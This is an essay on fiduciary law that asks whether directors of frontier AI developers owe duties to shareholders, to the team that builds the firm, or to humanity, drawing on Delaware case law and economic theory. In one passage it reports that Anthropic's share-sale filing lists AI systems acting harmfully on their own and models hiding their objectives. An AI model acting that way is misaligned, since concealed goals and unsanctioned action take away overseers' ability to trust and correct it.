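# To Whom Should the Directors of a Frontier AI Company Owe Their Duties?

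## What a fiduciary duty is and who owes one at an AI company

A fiduciary is a person who must by law use entrusted power to serve another's interests or a set purpose, not their own interests. Trustees are the oldest example, but business partners and company directors are fiduciaries too. The beneficiary is the person or group whose interests the fiduciary must serve.

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day, and their directors are fiduciaries like the directors of any other company. People disagree about who the beneficiary should be. The traditional answer is the shareholders. Some scholars would add everyone who invests something in the firm that they cannot easily withdraw, such as years of specialized work, and others would add everyone the company affects. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made the broadest claim. *The Punctilio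 of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) quotes a statement of principles in which the company says "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

### Loyalty, care and good faith

The duty of loyalty forbids directors from putting their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the beneficiary's. A director who owns a stake in a chip supplier and quietly steers a contract to it has a loyalty problem even if the chips are good.

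The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to monitor the business afterwards. A board that approved the release of a powerful model after ten minutes of discussion, without asking for the test results, might breach this duty. But courts in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, find a breach only when directors were grossly negligent. Delaware also lets a company's charter waive money damages against directors for such breaches, and most large companies have adopted that waiver.

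Good faith requires a director to honestly try to serve the company. A director who knowingly ignores a duty, or knowingly has the company break the law, acts in bad faith. Delaware's courts treat good faith as part of the duty of loyalty, and a company's charter cannot waive damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

The standard illustration of strict loyalty is a dispute over a hotel lease. In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease on the Hotel Bristol in Manhattan to turn it into shops and offices, and a woolen merchant named Morton Meinhard agreed to provide half the money. Meinhard would get 40 percent of the net profits for the first five years and half after that, and the two would split any losses equally. Salmon alone ran the building. In January 1922, with less than four months left on the lease, the landowner offered Salmon a new lease on the whole surrounding tract, renewable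 for up to eighty years, with a $3 million building to go up on it. Salmon signed through a company he controlled without telling Meinhard, who found out in February and sued.

Meinhard won in the New York Court of Appeals (*Meinhard v Salmon*, 1928). Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo described the standard for people in Salmon's position as "Not honesty alone, but the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive." (A punctilio is a fine point of conduct.) Cardozo accepted that Salmon had probably meant no fraud and had very likely assumed he was free to take the deal. He also refused to speculate about whether Meinhard could have won the new lease if he had known about it. Salmon was still liable because he had denied his partner any chance to compete. The court let Salmon settle the matter by giving Meinhard half the shares in the new leasing company, less one, so that Salmon kept control.

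Judge Andrews dissented. He read the cases to mean that courts apply a rigid rule to trustees and executors, but in looser relationships they examine the facts and require only fair dealing and scrupulous honesty. *The Story of Meinhard v. Salmon* says Cardozo's version still defined how lawyers thought about fiduciary duty eight decades later.

Meinhard's interests were easy to identify, though, because he was the only beneficiary, he was in court, and the judges could express his loss as a share of a lease.

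### Who owes duties at an AI developer

Directors sit on the board, which has the legal authority to run the company and to hire and fire its chief executive. Officers are the executives who run the company day to day, and in Delaware they owe the same duties of loyalty and care as directors. One person can be both. Dario Amodei, for example, is Anthropic's chief executive and also sits on its board.

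Ordinary shareholders owe no fiduciary duties and can vote in their own interest. A controlling shareholder does owe duties, because someone who can choose the board could use the company to enrich themselves at the other shareholders' expense. Meta is the clearest example among AI developers. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to its shareholders, holding companies tied to its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had about 56.1 percent of the votes on October 20, 2026, when they approved a new class of non-voting stock. The law required no other shareholder's consent. A committee of independent directors had recommended the plan, but union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in business disputes. They argue that the plan would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares while securing his voting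 control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*.

Investors, rather than a founder, can control a company. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that a group of venture capital firms often holds most of the votes in a typical start-up. The board answers to the stockholders, which in practice means those firms, and the firms use the board to influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it sells itself.

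OpenAI also has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors of the company that runs the business. The Foundation has no owners, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose. Latsonas explains that neither donors nor the people a charity means to help can generally sue to enforce its purpose, so enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general. Anyone who sits on both boards owes two sets of duties, which could conflict.

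Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), part of its paperwork for selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The directors it elects do not have to do what its trustees want. They owe Anthropic the same duties as directors elected by the shareholders, while the trustees owe their duties under the terms of the trust.

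### What it means to owe a duty to the corporation

Company directors owe their duties to the corporation or, as Delaware judges tend to put it, to "the corporation and its stockholders." A corporation is a legal person that owns the computers, signs the contracts and can sue in its own name. When a director steals from it, the corporation is the victim and receives any money recovered. This is why shareholders so often use a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors.

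When directors owe their duties to the corporation, somebody still has to decide whose welfare counts as the corporation's, because a corporation has no welfare of its own.

Suppose the board of an AI developer is deciding whether to delay a new model for three more months of safety tests. The delay costs revenue, and a rival may release first. Shareholders probably lose, unless the tests prevent a disaster that would have crashed the share price. Employees who hold shares lose too, though some may have taken the job because the company promised to be careful. The delay benefits the people a dangerous model would hurt, most of whom have never dealt with the company. Two directors could vote opposite ways and both sincerely say they acted in the best interests of the corporation. The debate over directors' duties is about whose interests that phrase should cover.

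### Five questions to ask of any duty

Knowing the beneficiary of a duty is not enough for a director to decide what to do or for a court to decide when to step in. Five questions identify the duty's other parts.

1. To whom does the director owe the duty? It could be one investor, as in *Meinhard*, or all shareholders, or everyone the company affects. Some duties have a purpose in place of a beneficiary.
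2. What does the director owe? Handing over a secret profit is a precise obligation. Weighing several groups' interests against each other is a much vaguer one.
3. How strictly does a court review the decision? Cardozo left Salmon almost no room. Directors who make an ordinary business decision with no personal stake in it get far more, because of a presumption in their favor called the business judgment rule.
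4. Who may sue? Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim standing. If nobody has standing to enforce a duty, it works more like a promise.
5. Who can remove the directors? Removal needs no proof of wrongdoing and no judge, so directors may worry about it more than about lawsuits.

Shareholders can be owed a duty, and be able to sue over it, without having the power to remove the directors. Meta's public shareholders are beneficiaries under any theory, and they can sue, as the pension funds did, but they cannot vote out a single director while Zuckerberg's side holds 56.1 percent of the votes. Anthropic's new shareholders are in a similar position. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that its governance structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For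 AI IPOs*.

### The legal form of each leading developer

An American company chooses the state where it incorporates, and that state's law governs its directors' duties wherever its offices are. It also chooses a legal form. An ordinary business corporation has no public mission unless it writes one into its governing documents. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public benefit.

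Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, incorporated in Delaware in 2015. Meta is governed by Delaware's general corporation law, according to its notice to shareholders. SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on September 30 lists Texas as its state of incorporation. The leading developers compared as follows late in 2026.

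| Developer | Legal form | State | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Shareholders |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg's holding companies in the majority |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Shareholders |
| Anthropic | PBC | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority; shareholders choose the rest, with 50.1 percent of the votes in the co-founders' hands |
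| OpenAI Group | PBC | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation |

These forms can change. In 2025, Fan and Nguyen grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups that had built a public good into their governance. The aims they listed included safety, benefit to humanity and a better collective understanding of the universe. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation best known for rockets, whose directors now sit at the top of the corporate group.

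OpenAI's structure has changed even more. Latsonas traces it from a 2015 Delaware nonprofit whose certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain for anyone, through a 2019 arrangement that capped investors' returns, to the PBC of October 2025. That last change left Microsoft with roughly 27 percent of the company, employees, former employees and other investors with 47 percent, and the Foundation with the rest. The directors' duties now cover profit as well as the mission, but the mission is supposed to come first on safety and security questions.

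### Why the choice of beneficiary matters more here

At most companies, the choice of beneficiary affects things like wages, dividends and whether a factory stays open. A bad decision can matter a great deal to the people involved, but the harm is usually limited. Anthropic has told its investors that the harm from its technology may have no limit.

Anthropic had to disclose its risks when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that this worry exists even "within our organization." About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including AI systems that act harmfully on their own and at scale, and models that get better at hiding their objectives. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines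 AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), no company in modern history had gone to such extremes in an IPO filing. Mills also highlights an admission relevant to the directors, that Anthropic's success depends on building the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than the company can develop safety measures to match.

A week later Anthropic amended the filing to say that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The sale still went ahead, and on November 18 Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion in total.

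Lawyers list every risk they can think of, because investors find it hard to sue over a danger that the company disclosed, so the 94 pages of risk warnings in Anthropic's registration statement do not measure how dangerous the technology is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains by contrast that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Either way, a majority of the company's directors must sign it, so Anthropic's board would have a hard time claiming later that nobody had raised these dangers.

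The passage most relevant to directors' duties may be one about insurance. Nolan quotes the filing's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The law shields shareholders from the company's debts, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Victims can collect only from the company's assets and its insurance, and people outside the company bear any remaining loss.

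Suppose, for example, that a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would wipe it out and do $10 trillion of damage in total. The expected loss is $10 billion for the shareholders and $100 billion for everyone together. If extra precautions costing $30 billion would remove the risk entirely, the board should pay for them if it counts everyone's losses, but not if it counts only the value of the shares. Shareholders' interests are not always this far from everyone else's, since shareholders also have to live in the world that the accident damages. How closely those interests align depends on who the shareholders are and what else they own.

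## Duties to shareholders

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors must manage the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Delaware law comes close to requiring this at ordinary corporations such as Alphabet and Meta. Most defenders of the view argue that a board will usually do the most good overall if it serves only shareholders, provided that contracts and regulation protect everyone else. They don't claim that shareholders matter more than other people. Their argument depends heavily on the protections from contracts and regulation when an AI developer could do more damage than it could pay for.

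### The argument for shareholder primacy

Employees, lenders and suppliers have contracts that fix what the company owes them. Shareholders are the residual claimants, meaning they get whatever remains after the company pays those claims. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware opinion about Meta, Vice Chancellor Laster gives the example of a company worth $100 with debts of $70, which leaves $30 for the shareholders. If good management raises the company's value to $110, the shareholders get the whole gain, and if bad management lowers it to $90, they bear the whole loss. So directors who try to make the remainder as large as possible will normally make the whole company as valuable as they can, and the other groups still get what their contracts promise.

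A single goal also makes directors easier to judge, a point the economist Michael Jensen made against stakeholder theory. In the classic version of the argument, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is answerable to neither, because the manager can excuse failing one by citing the duty to the other. The head of an AI developer, for example, can attribute a missed revenue target to caution, and later excuse harm caused by a model by saying the company needed revenue to keep up with its rivals.

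Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine* that executives who spend company money on social causes are in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax, although nobody elected them to do either. He thought taxing and spending for social purposes was the government's job, and that companies should pursue profit within the law and ordinary ethical custom. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, in *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), said that informed opinion around the world had settled on a similar division of labor, in which corporate law should make managers answer to shareholders, while contracts and other kinds of law, such as environmental law, protect everyone else.

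A duty to shareholders is also fairly easy to enforce in theory, since shareholders can sue and, at most companies, vote the board out. But the business judgment rule makes most of those lawsuits hard to win.

### What the courts have required

The most famous judicial statement of shareholder primacy came from a dispute over the Ford Motor Company's profits. The company made about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the stock, announced that it would stop paying special dividends. He also cut the price of the car from $440 to $360 and planned to roughly double the plant and build a smelter. Ford said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who together owned a tenth of the company, sued.

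In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end. The court ordered the company to pay a special dividend of about $19 million but refused to stop its expansion. The judges said they were not business experts and noted that the company had a record of capable management and could raise prices again at any time.

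Ford could have offered a more businesslike defense. He expected the smelter to save nine or ten dollars a car, and Roe (2021) notes that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its huge new River Rouge factory. His testimony hurt his case because it gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. They did not object to smaller acts of generosity, such as building a hospital for the workers.

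In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery dealt with two businessmen who also had little enthusiasm for making a profit. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, and eBay owned the other 28.4 percent, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men spent six months quietly preparing defenses. One was a rights plan, or "poison pill," under which craigslist would issue a large number of almost free new shares if eBay bought even another 0.01 percent. Newmark and Buckmaster said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture after both of them had died, when eBay could buy shares from their heirs.

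The court canceled the plan. It held that pursuing other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders," and it found that the two men had made no serious attempt to prove that craigslist's culture would do so. It also canceled a share issue that diluted eBay's stake, but let them keep a new election schedule that stopped eBay from choosing a director by itself. The court didn't order craigslist to charge for more of its ads, and Newmark and Buckmaster could go on running it much as before, since judges don't question rational decisions about pricing or pay. But they couldn't use a poison pill to bind future owners to their preferences. The founders of an AI developer with an ordinary charter would face the same difficulty if they used such a device to preserve a culture of safety.

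Directors have the least freedom when a company is for sale. In the 1980s the Delaware Supreme Court heard a dispute over the sale of Revlon, the cosmetics company. Revlon had earlier swapped ten million of its shares for notes, a kind of debt, and the notes had since fallen in value. Pantry Pride was bidding $56.25 a share for the company, but the board preferred Forstmann Little, a private equity firm that offered $57.25 and promised to support the value of the notes. In return, the directors agreed to terms that would end the auction.

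In *Revlon*, the court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. As Laster explains the decision, a board may normally look after other groups if doing so brings some related benefit to the shareholders. Once directors have decided to sell the company for cash, the shareholders will have no long-term stake that other groups' goodwill could benefit, so the directors' job is to get the best price. The noteholders already had whatever rights their contract gave them.

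Venture capital firms usually hold preferred stock, which carries a contractual right to payment before the common stock. Directors generally owe preferred shareholders fiduciary duties only with respect to rights they share with common shareholders. Where the two groups' interests conflict, the board should generally favor the common shareholders. When a software company called Trados was sold for $60 million in 2005, all of the money went to the preferred shareholders and a bonus plan for managers. A common shareholder sued. In 2013 the court found that the directors had not dealt fairly with the common shareholders, but that nothing was a fair price for their stock because it had been worth nothing before the sale.

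Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows how these rules can affect a company with an important public role. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit. Its IPO filing gives it wiggle room* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who imagines that Twitter's directors considered Musk the wrong person to police the public square. But Gadinis says that refusing Musk's offer would have breached their duties, because it was so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

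Delaware directors can sometimes refuse a takeover bid. In a case about the gas supplier Airgas, the Court of Chancery let the board keep its poison pill in place because the directors believed in good faith that the offer was too low. But that reason gets harder to give as the price rises. If a rival with a poor safety record offered twice the market price for an AI developer with an ordinary charter, the directors could argue that the company was worth even more, provided they honestly believed it. Their legal position would be much weaker if their only objection were that the buyer would be dangerous.

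### Harm larger than the company

The parties in these cases disputed money they had some claim to. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no claim on the company until it harmed them.

Because of limited liability, the shareholders of a $1 trillion company lose no more from an accident that does $10 trillion of damage than from one that does $1 trillion. A board that thinks only about share value has no reason to pay extra to prevent the larger accident.

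Lenders face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a company owes $70 but is worth only $60, so its shares are worthless. It can make a bet that will leave it worth either $90 or $10 with equal probability. The bet lowers the company's expected value from $60 to $50, but shareholders should still want it, because they have a one-in-two chance of $20 and nothing to lose. Lenders anticipate this and write restrictions into their loans. Delaware also lets creditors sue on the company's behalf once it is insolvent, although, as Laster notes, directors still owe their duties to the corporation, not the creditors. Unlike a lender, a stranger who might die in an attack that an AI model made possible has no chance to negotiate terms with the company.

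In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, attacks the residual-claimant argument. He calls it "nonsense" to suppose that shareholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone with a legitimate claim. Companies pay out profits all the time, and investors often get back all their capital and more from companies that never make up for the damage their products do. His examples of harmful products include asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline. A defender could reply that shareholders' claims do rank behind all the others that the law recognizes, and that the law was slow to recognize claims for these harms. That reply won't help much if an AI developer pays out its profits years before anyone can trace the harm to it.

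Friedman would rely on regulation, which Delaware law strengthens somewhat by forbidding directors to break the law for profit. Easterbrook and Fischel once argued that managers should break economic regulations when it pays, because the penalty shows how much the government cares. Delaware's courts reject this, and Laster says it is wrong as a statement of Delaware corporate law. Suppose a statute required three months of safety tests, and skipping them would earn a developer $500 million and incur a $1 million fine. Directors who knowingly skipped the tests would breach their duty of loyalty even though the shareholders came out ahead.

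All this assumes that a legislature has passed the statute. As a judge, Strine told reformers that directors must treat shareholder welfare as their only end and that anyone who disliked the results should ask for stronger regulation. He still wants regulation but now worries that companies spend money to weaken it. He would let companies spend on politics only under a plan that a supermajority of shareholders had approved. Corporate lobbying against regulation is a serious problem for Friedman's proposed division of labor. If lobbying for weaker rules is legal and profitable, a board loyal to shareholders has a reason to do it, and outsiders lose the protection that was supposed to make shareholder primacy acceptable.

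### What else shareholders care about

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that directors should serve shareholders but not that they should maximize the value of the shares. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they point out that many shareholders would give up some profit to avoid doing harm. Friedman would have told these shareholders to give their dividends to a good cause. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if a donor can undo the harm about as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings would probably do better to stop the company from selling high-capacity gun magazines than to donate the profits to gun control.

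The argument that directors should serve shareholders' welfare, and not only the share price, seems even stronger for AI companies. If thieves copy a dangerous model, shareholders can't use their dividends to undo the theft. Shareholders also care about their own survival, and the share price is a poor measure of that.

Hart and Zingales propose that companies hold votes to find out what their shareholders want. At Meta, though, Zuckerberg's side would decide the result, and at Anthropic the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes for the directors shareholders elect. At companies without a controlling group, investment funds cast many of the votes, and Strine argues that the funds' incentives push them toward short-term profit even when the people whose savings they manage would want something else. Shareholder votes also exclude people who own no shares.

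A purely financial argument leads in a similar direction. Many investors own a small piece of nearly every large company, so if one company damages the rest of the economy, they lose money on their other holdings. Consider again the $1 trillion company with a 1 percent chance of an accident that would destroy it and do $10 trillion of damage in total. The expected loss on its own shares is $10 billion, which doesn't justify $30 billion of precautions. But if half of the other $9 trillion of damage fell on companies that the same investors own, their expected loss would rise by $45 billion, and they should want the precautions. If only a fifth did, their total expected loss would be $28 billion, and they should refuse. The argument therefore depends on how much of the damage would show up in stock prices, and deaths among people who own nothing would have very little effect on those.

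James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to make this the law by suing Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors for raising the company's value at the expense of the wider economy. He said that institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, owned 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, while Zuckerberg and the directors had a lot of their wealth in Meta alone. The complaint drew on leaked documents about harm to teenage Instagram users. It also compared the $5 billion of safety spending that Meta's board had highlighted with the $44 billion the company spent buying back stock in 2021.

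Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that when Delaware judges speak of duties to "the corporation and its stockholders," they mean the holders of that company's stock, in their capacity as its holders. *Revlon* weakened McRitchie's argument because many of its noteholders were probably still shareholders too, and the Delaware Supreme Court had given their interests as noteholders no weight. McRitchie could quote Easterbrook and Fischel, who had written that an investor with a diversified portfolio doesn't want one company to gain at another's expense. Laster answered that they had assumed this without citing any law, and had never proposed that directors owe their duties to such investors.

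He also doubted that the change would do as much good as McRitchie hoped. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, two law professors he cites, point out that people who own several competing companies would gain if those companies all produced less and charged more. Common owners of AI developers might welcome a slower race to release new models, which could make everyone safer, but they might also welcome higher prices.

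Laster took harm to outsiders seriously but thought state corporate law was the wrong tool for preventing it, since a company that disliked Delaware's rules could incorporate elsewhere. SpaceX had reincorporated in Texas earlier that year. He added that any company can adopt McRitchie's model voluntarily, and drafted charter clauses to do so.

McRitchie does not appear to have appealed. The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore not ruled directly on the question, although Laster thought that its earlier decisions had settled it. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024), accepts that courts can't force directors to consider shareholders' other investments but argues that directors may choose to. Boards already take those investments into account in other ways. Diversified investors don't mind much if one company fails, so they encourage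 each company to take more risk, and boards often go along. This calls for caution in relying on such investors for safety. They have good reason to fear an accident that damages the whole economy, but they may accept a gamble that could bankrupt a single AI developer.

### How much directors can spend on safety

Directors of an ordinary corporation can spend a good deal on safety and still follow shareholder primacy. Their duty is to maximize the company's value over the long term, and a company can lose customers and staff and face lawsuits for years after an accident. Laster calls it a caricature to say that directors must ignore society, because a company that becomes a pariah will not create lasting value for its shareholders.

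In *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), Einer Elhauge argues that managers have always had some legal freedom to give up profits for the public good, and that courts could not remove it without severely weakening the business judgment rule. Almost any decent act might eventually pay off through a better reputation, so judges can't reliably distinguish a sacrifice from an investment. Elhauge also thinks this freedom is useful. People who run their own businesses feel moral and social pressure to behave well. Distant shareholders mostly don't, but managers can respond to that pressure in their place. The freedom is limited because managers who give away too much may lose a shareholder vote or attract a takeover bid.

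This fits uneasily with the requirement in *eBay* that every purpose must eventually bring value to shareholders, but the two rarely conflict in practice. In the example of the $1 trillion company, the value of the shares alone justifies spending $10 billion on precautions. The other $20 billion is 2 percent of the company's value. A board could probably defend spending it by citing customers' trust, recruitment and the risk of harsher regulation, as long as the directors believed what they said. They would repeat Henry Ford's mistake if they announced that they were deliberately making shareholders poorer to protect strangers.

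The same freedom protects directors who decide not to spend the extra $20 billion. A court is unlikely to hold them liable for that decision as long as they obey the law and make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. Shareholder primacy therefore gives directors wide discretion to be cautious but requires little of them if they are reckless.

Strine would try to improve how boards use their discretion. He wants directors to be able to explain how their company uses AI to make money, and to see the important systems in operation themselves. He also wants a separate board committee for the risks of the company's main business, because audit committees already have enough to do with the accounts. He thinks employees' pay shouldn't depend on sales alone.

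His bigger proposal is to make companies strictly liable, at least at first, when their AI harms people, meaning that they would have to pay even if nobody could prove they had been careless. If the company that used the AI couldn't cover the damage, liability would pass up through its owners to a parent with enough money, and if necessary to the individual investors. In the $1 trillion example, investors who had to pay for all the damage would face an expected loss of $100 billion, so even a board that cared only about investors would buy the precautions.

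It would be hard to collect trillions of dollars from millions of small investors, many of whom might have sold their shares before the accident. Investors could also go bankrupt, so their losses would still be capped, though at a higher level. Liability also works only if some of the victims survive to sue. To prevent the worst accidents, a duty would have to change what directors do beforehand, whether or not anyone could make the company pay afterwards.

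## Duties to the team that builds the firm

The argument for shareholder primacy depends on employees, lenders and suppliers being able to protect themselves by contract. Margaret Blair, an economist, and Lynn Stout, a law professor, thought they often can't. An engineer who spends five years learning one company's systems has knowledge worth much less anywhere else, and no contract could cover every way the company might later take advantage of that. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, Blair and Stout (1999) argued that the board of a public company exists to protect everyone who makes an investment they can't easily withdraw, including shareholders, and to mediate impartially among them.

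### Why teams work less than they should

The theory starts from a problem that Holmström (1982) studied in *Moral Hazard in Teams*: how to pay a team when everyone can see what it produced but nobody can see how hard each member worked.

Suppose two people make efforts a₁ and a₂ and together produce a₁ + a₂. An effort of a costs the person who makes it a²/2. Each extra bit of effort adds the same amount to output but is more tiring than the last. Together they do best when each makes an effort of 1. They then produce 2 at a total cost of 1, which leaves a surplus of 1.

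If they split the output equally, each person bears the whole cost of their extra effort but gets only half of what it produces. Each therefore chooses a to maximize a/2 − a²/2, which gives a = 0.5. Together they produce 1 at a cost of 0.25, so the surplus falls to 0.75. An unequal split lowers the surplus further. Output stays at 1, but the person with the larger share works more, which raises their cost by more than it lowers the other's.

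| Division of output | Efforts | Output | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 70 percent and 30 percent | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Everything to one person | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best possible efforts | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The problem gets much worse as the team grows. A hundred people with equal shares would each choose an effort of 0.01, and their combined surplus would be just under 1 when it could have been 50.

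Holmström proved that no formula can fix this as long as the team divides everything it produces among its members. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, and a two-person example shows the main idea. Suppose some rule did get both people to choose an effort of 1. Slacking off to 0.9 would save one of them 0.095 in effort, so that person's pay must fall by at least 0.095 when output drops from 2 to 1.9. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the rule has to cut both people's pay by that much, or at least 0.19 in total. But if the team always pays out exactly what it produces, total pay can fall by only 0.1, the same amount as output.

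The team can keep its members from slacking off by agreeing to give up some of its output when it misses a target. For example, each of two members could get 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it doesn't. Neither would then slack off while the other was working. But if output came to 1.9, somebody outside the team would have to take it, and that outsider would want the team to fail. They could pay one member 1 to slack off slightly, collect the 1.9 and keep 0.9. So whoever takes the forfeited output must have no influence over the work.

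Holmström concluded that firms where ownership and labor are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that share everything among the people who do the work. Blair and Stout rejected the natural reading of this, that the shareholders are the outsiders, because once a company has spent its shareholders' money on wages and specialized equipment, that money is as tied to the company as the engineer's knowledge. They said the outsider is the corporation itself, which holds the team's earnings until the board pays them out. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument, because members who expect a share of those earnings later haven't really given them up. A second problem, about investment, gives their case for a neutral board stronger support.

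### From the team to the board

Blair and Stout took this part of the theory from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales. For example, two researchers, A and B, want to develop a drug. Each has to put in years of work that will be worth little if the venture breaks up.

If A controls the venture, A can wait until B has done the work and then give B only enough to keep B from leaving. B will expect this and put in less effort. A may put in less effort too, since A could make money by threatening to sell the venture to someone else. If they share control, they may waste the gains on haggling, and if they fix their shares in advance, they face Holmström's problem again.

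Rajan and Zingales suggested that two people investing in a venture might do better by giving control to a third person who has no such investment and takes only a nominal share of the output. That person can divide the gains and dismiss anyone who doesn't contribute, so the two can invest with less fear of each other.

Blair and Stout said that the board plays this role in a public company. Founders give up control when they incorporate because otherwise other people wouldn't commit their money or careers, and the loss of control is real. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak founded Apple in 1976, and by 1985 Wozniak had resigned and the board had taken away Jobs's day-to-day responsibilities.

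The board doesn't have to settle every dispute, because people have a reason to compromise if the alternative is a decision by directors who may know little about the matter. Blair and Stout accepted that directors with little stake in the company might be careless, but they thought a board that wasted half the gains could still be better than an arrangement under which nobody dared to invest.

### What directors would owe

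Under the team production theory, directors owe their duties to the corporation, whose interests are the joint welfare of everyone who makes an investment specific to the firm. At most public companies, this group consists of executives, other employees and shareholders. It can also include lenders, or a town that has built roads and schools for the company's workers.

Blair and Stout argue that directors should consider all these groups but take orders from none of them. They therefore disagree with reformers who want employees to have board seats or the right to sue directors. Any group with that kind of power could use it to gain at the others' expense, and people would again be afraid to invest.

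Blair and Stout claimed that American law already worked roughly like this. Even a unanimous shareholder resolution can't force a board to pay a dividend or fire an executive. When shareholders win a derivative suit, the money goes to the company, where it also benefits lenders and staff. In *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case, the Delaware Supreme Court let directors consider the effect of a bid on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community. Blair and Stout read *Dodge v. Ford* as a dispute between shareholders of a closely held company. They thought *Revlon* covered companies about to come under one owner's control, where the board could no longer be neutral.

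The team production theory is right that directors have a lot of freedom, but Delaware's courts have become clearer about what that freedom is for since the theory was proposed. *eBay* in 2010 and *McRitchie* in 2024 both treated value for stockholders as the end directors must serve. A Delaware board can look after its engineers generously, as long as it believes that doing so will eventually benefit stockholders. The theory is therefore more persuasive today as a proposal than as a description of the law.

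### Votes, lawsuits and the missing rule of division

One objection to the team model is that only shareholders elect directors, and normally only they can bring derivative suits. In *New Game Plan or Business as Usual?*, Millon (2000) disputed the claim that corporate law follows the team model. Millon later agreed with Blair and Stout that directors are not the shareholders' agents, but still thought the law gives shareholders a special status.

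Blair and Stout replied that shareholders hold these rights partly on everyone's behalf. Electing directors would be chaotic if lenders, executives and staff all backed rival candidates. Shareholders mostly want the same thing, a higher share price, which is a rough guide to how well the whole company is doing. They also can't bargain with the company every day as employees can. Shareholders' lawsuits usually succeed only when directors have enriched themselves or been grossly careless, which hurts the whole team. When a company nears insolvency and shareholders start to favor reckless bets, Blair and Stout thought it made sense to let creditors sue instead.

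Blair and Stout's reply also relied on shareholders' votes being too weak to matter much. In 1999 they could say that boards in effect elected themselves. Shareholders have gained a good deal of power since, although Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, maintains that the theory still describes public companies well. It is hard to see how a board can stay neutral if one group of team members can replace it. Blair and Stout accepted this for companies with a controlling shareholder, and said their theory didn't apply to such companies.

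Meese (2002), in *The Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, objected that people in every kind of business make investments they can't withdraw, including in partnerships and private companies, most of which have no neutral board. Blair and Stout answered that founders choose to go public when they need other people to commit a lot to the firm. AI developers fit that answer poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic attracted scarce researchers and billions of dollars while still private.

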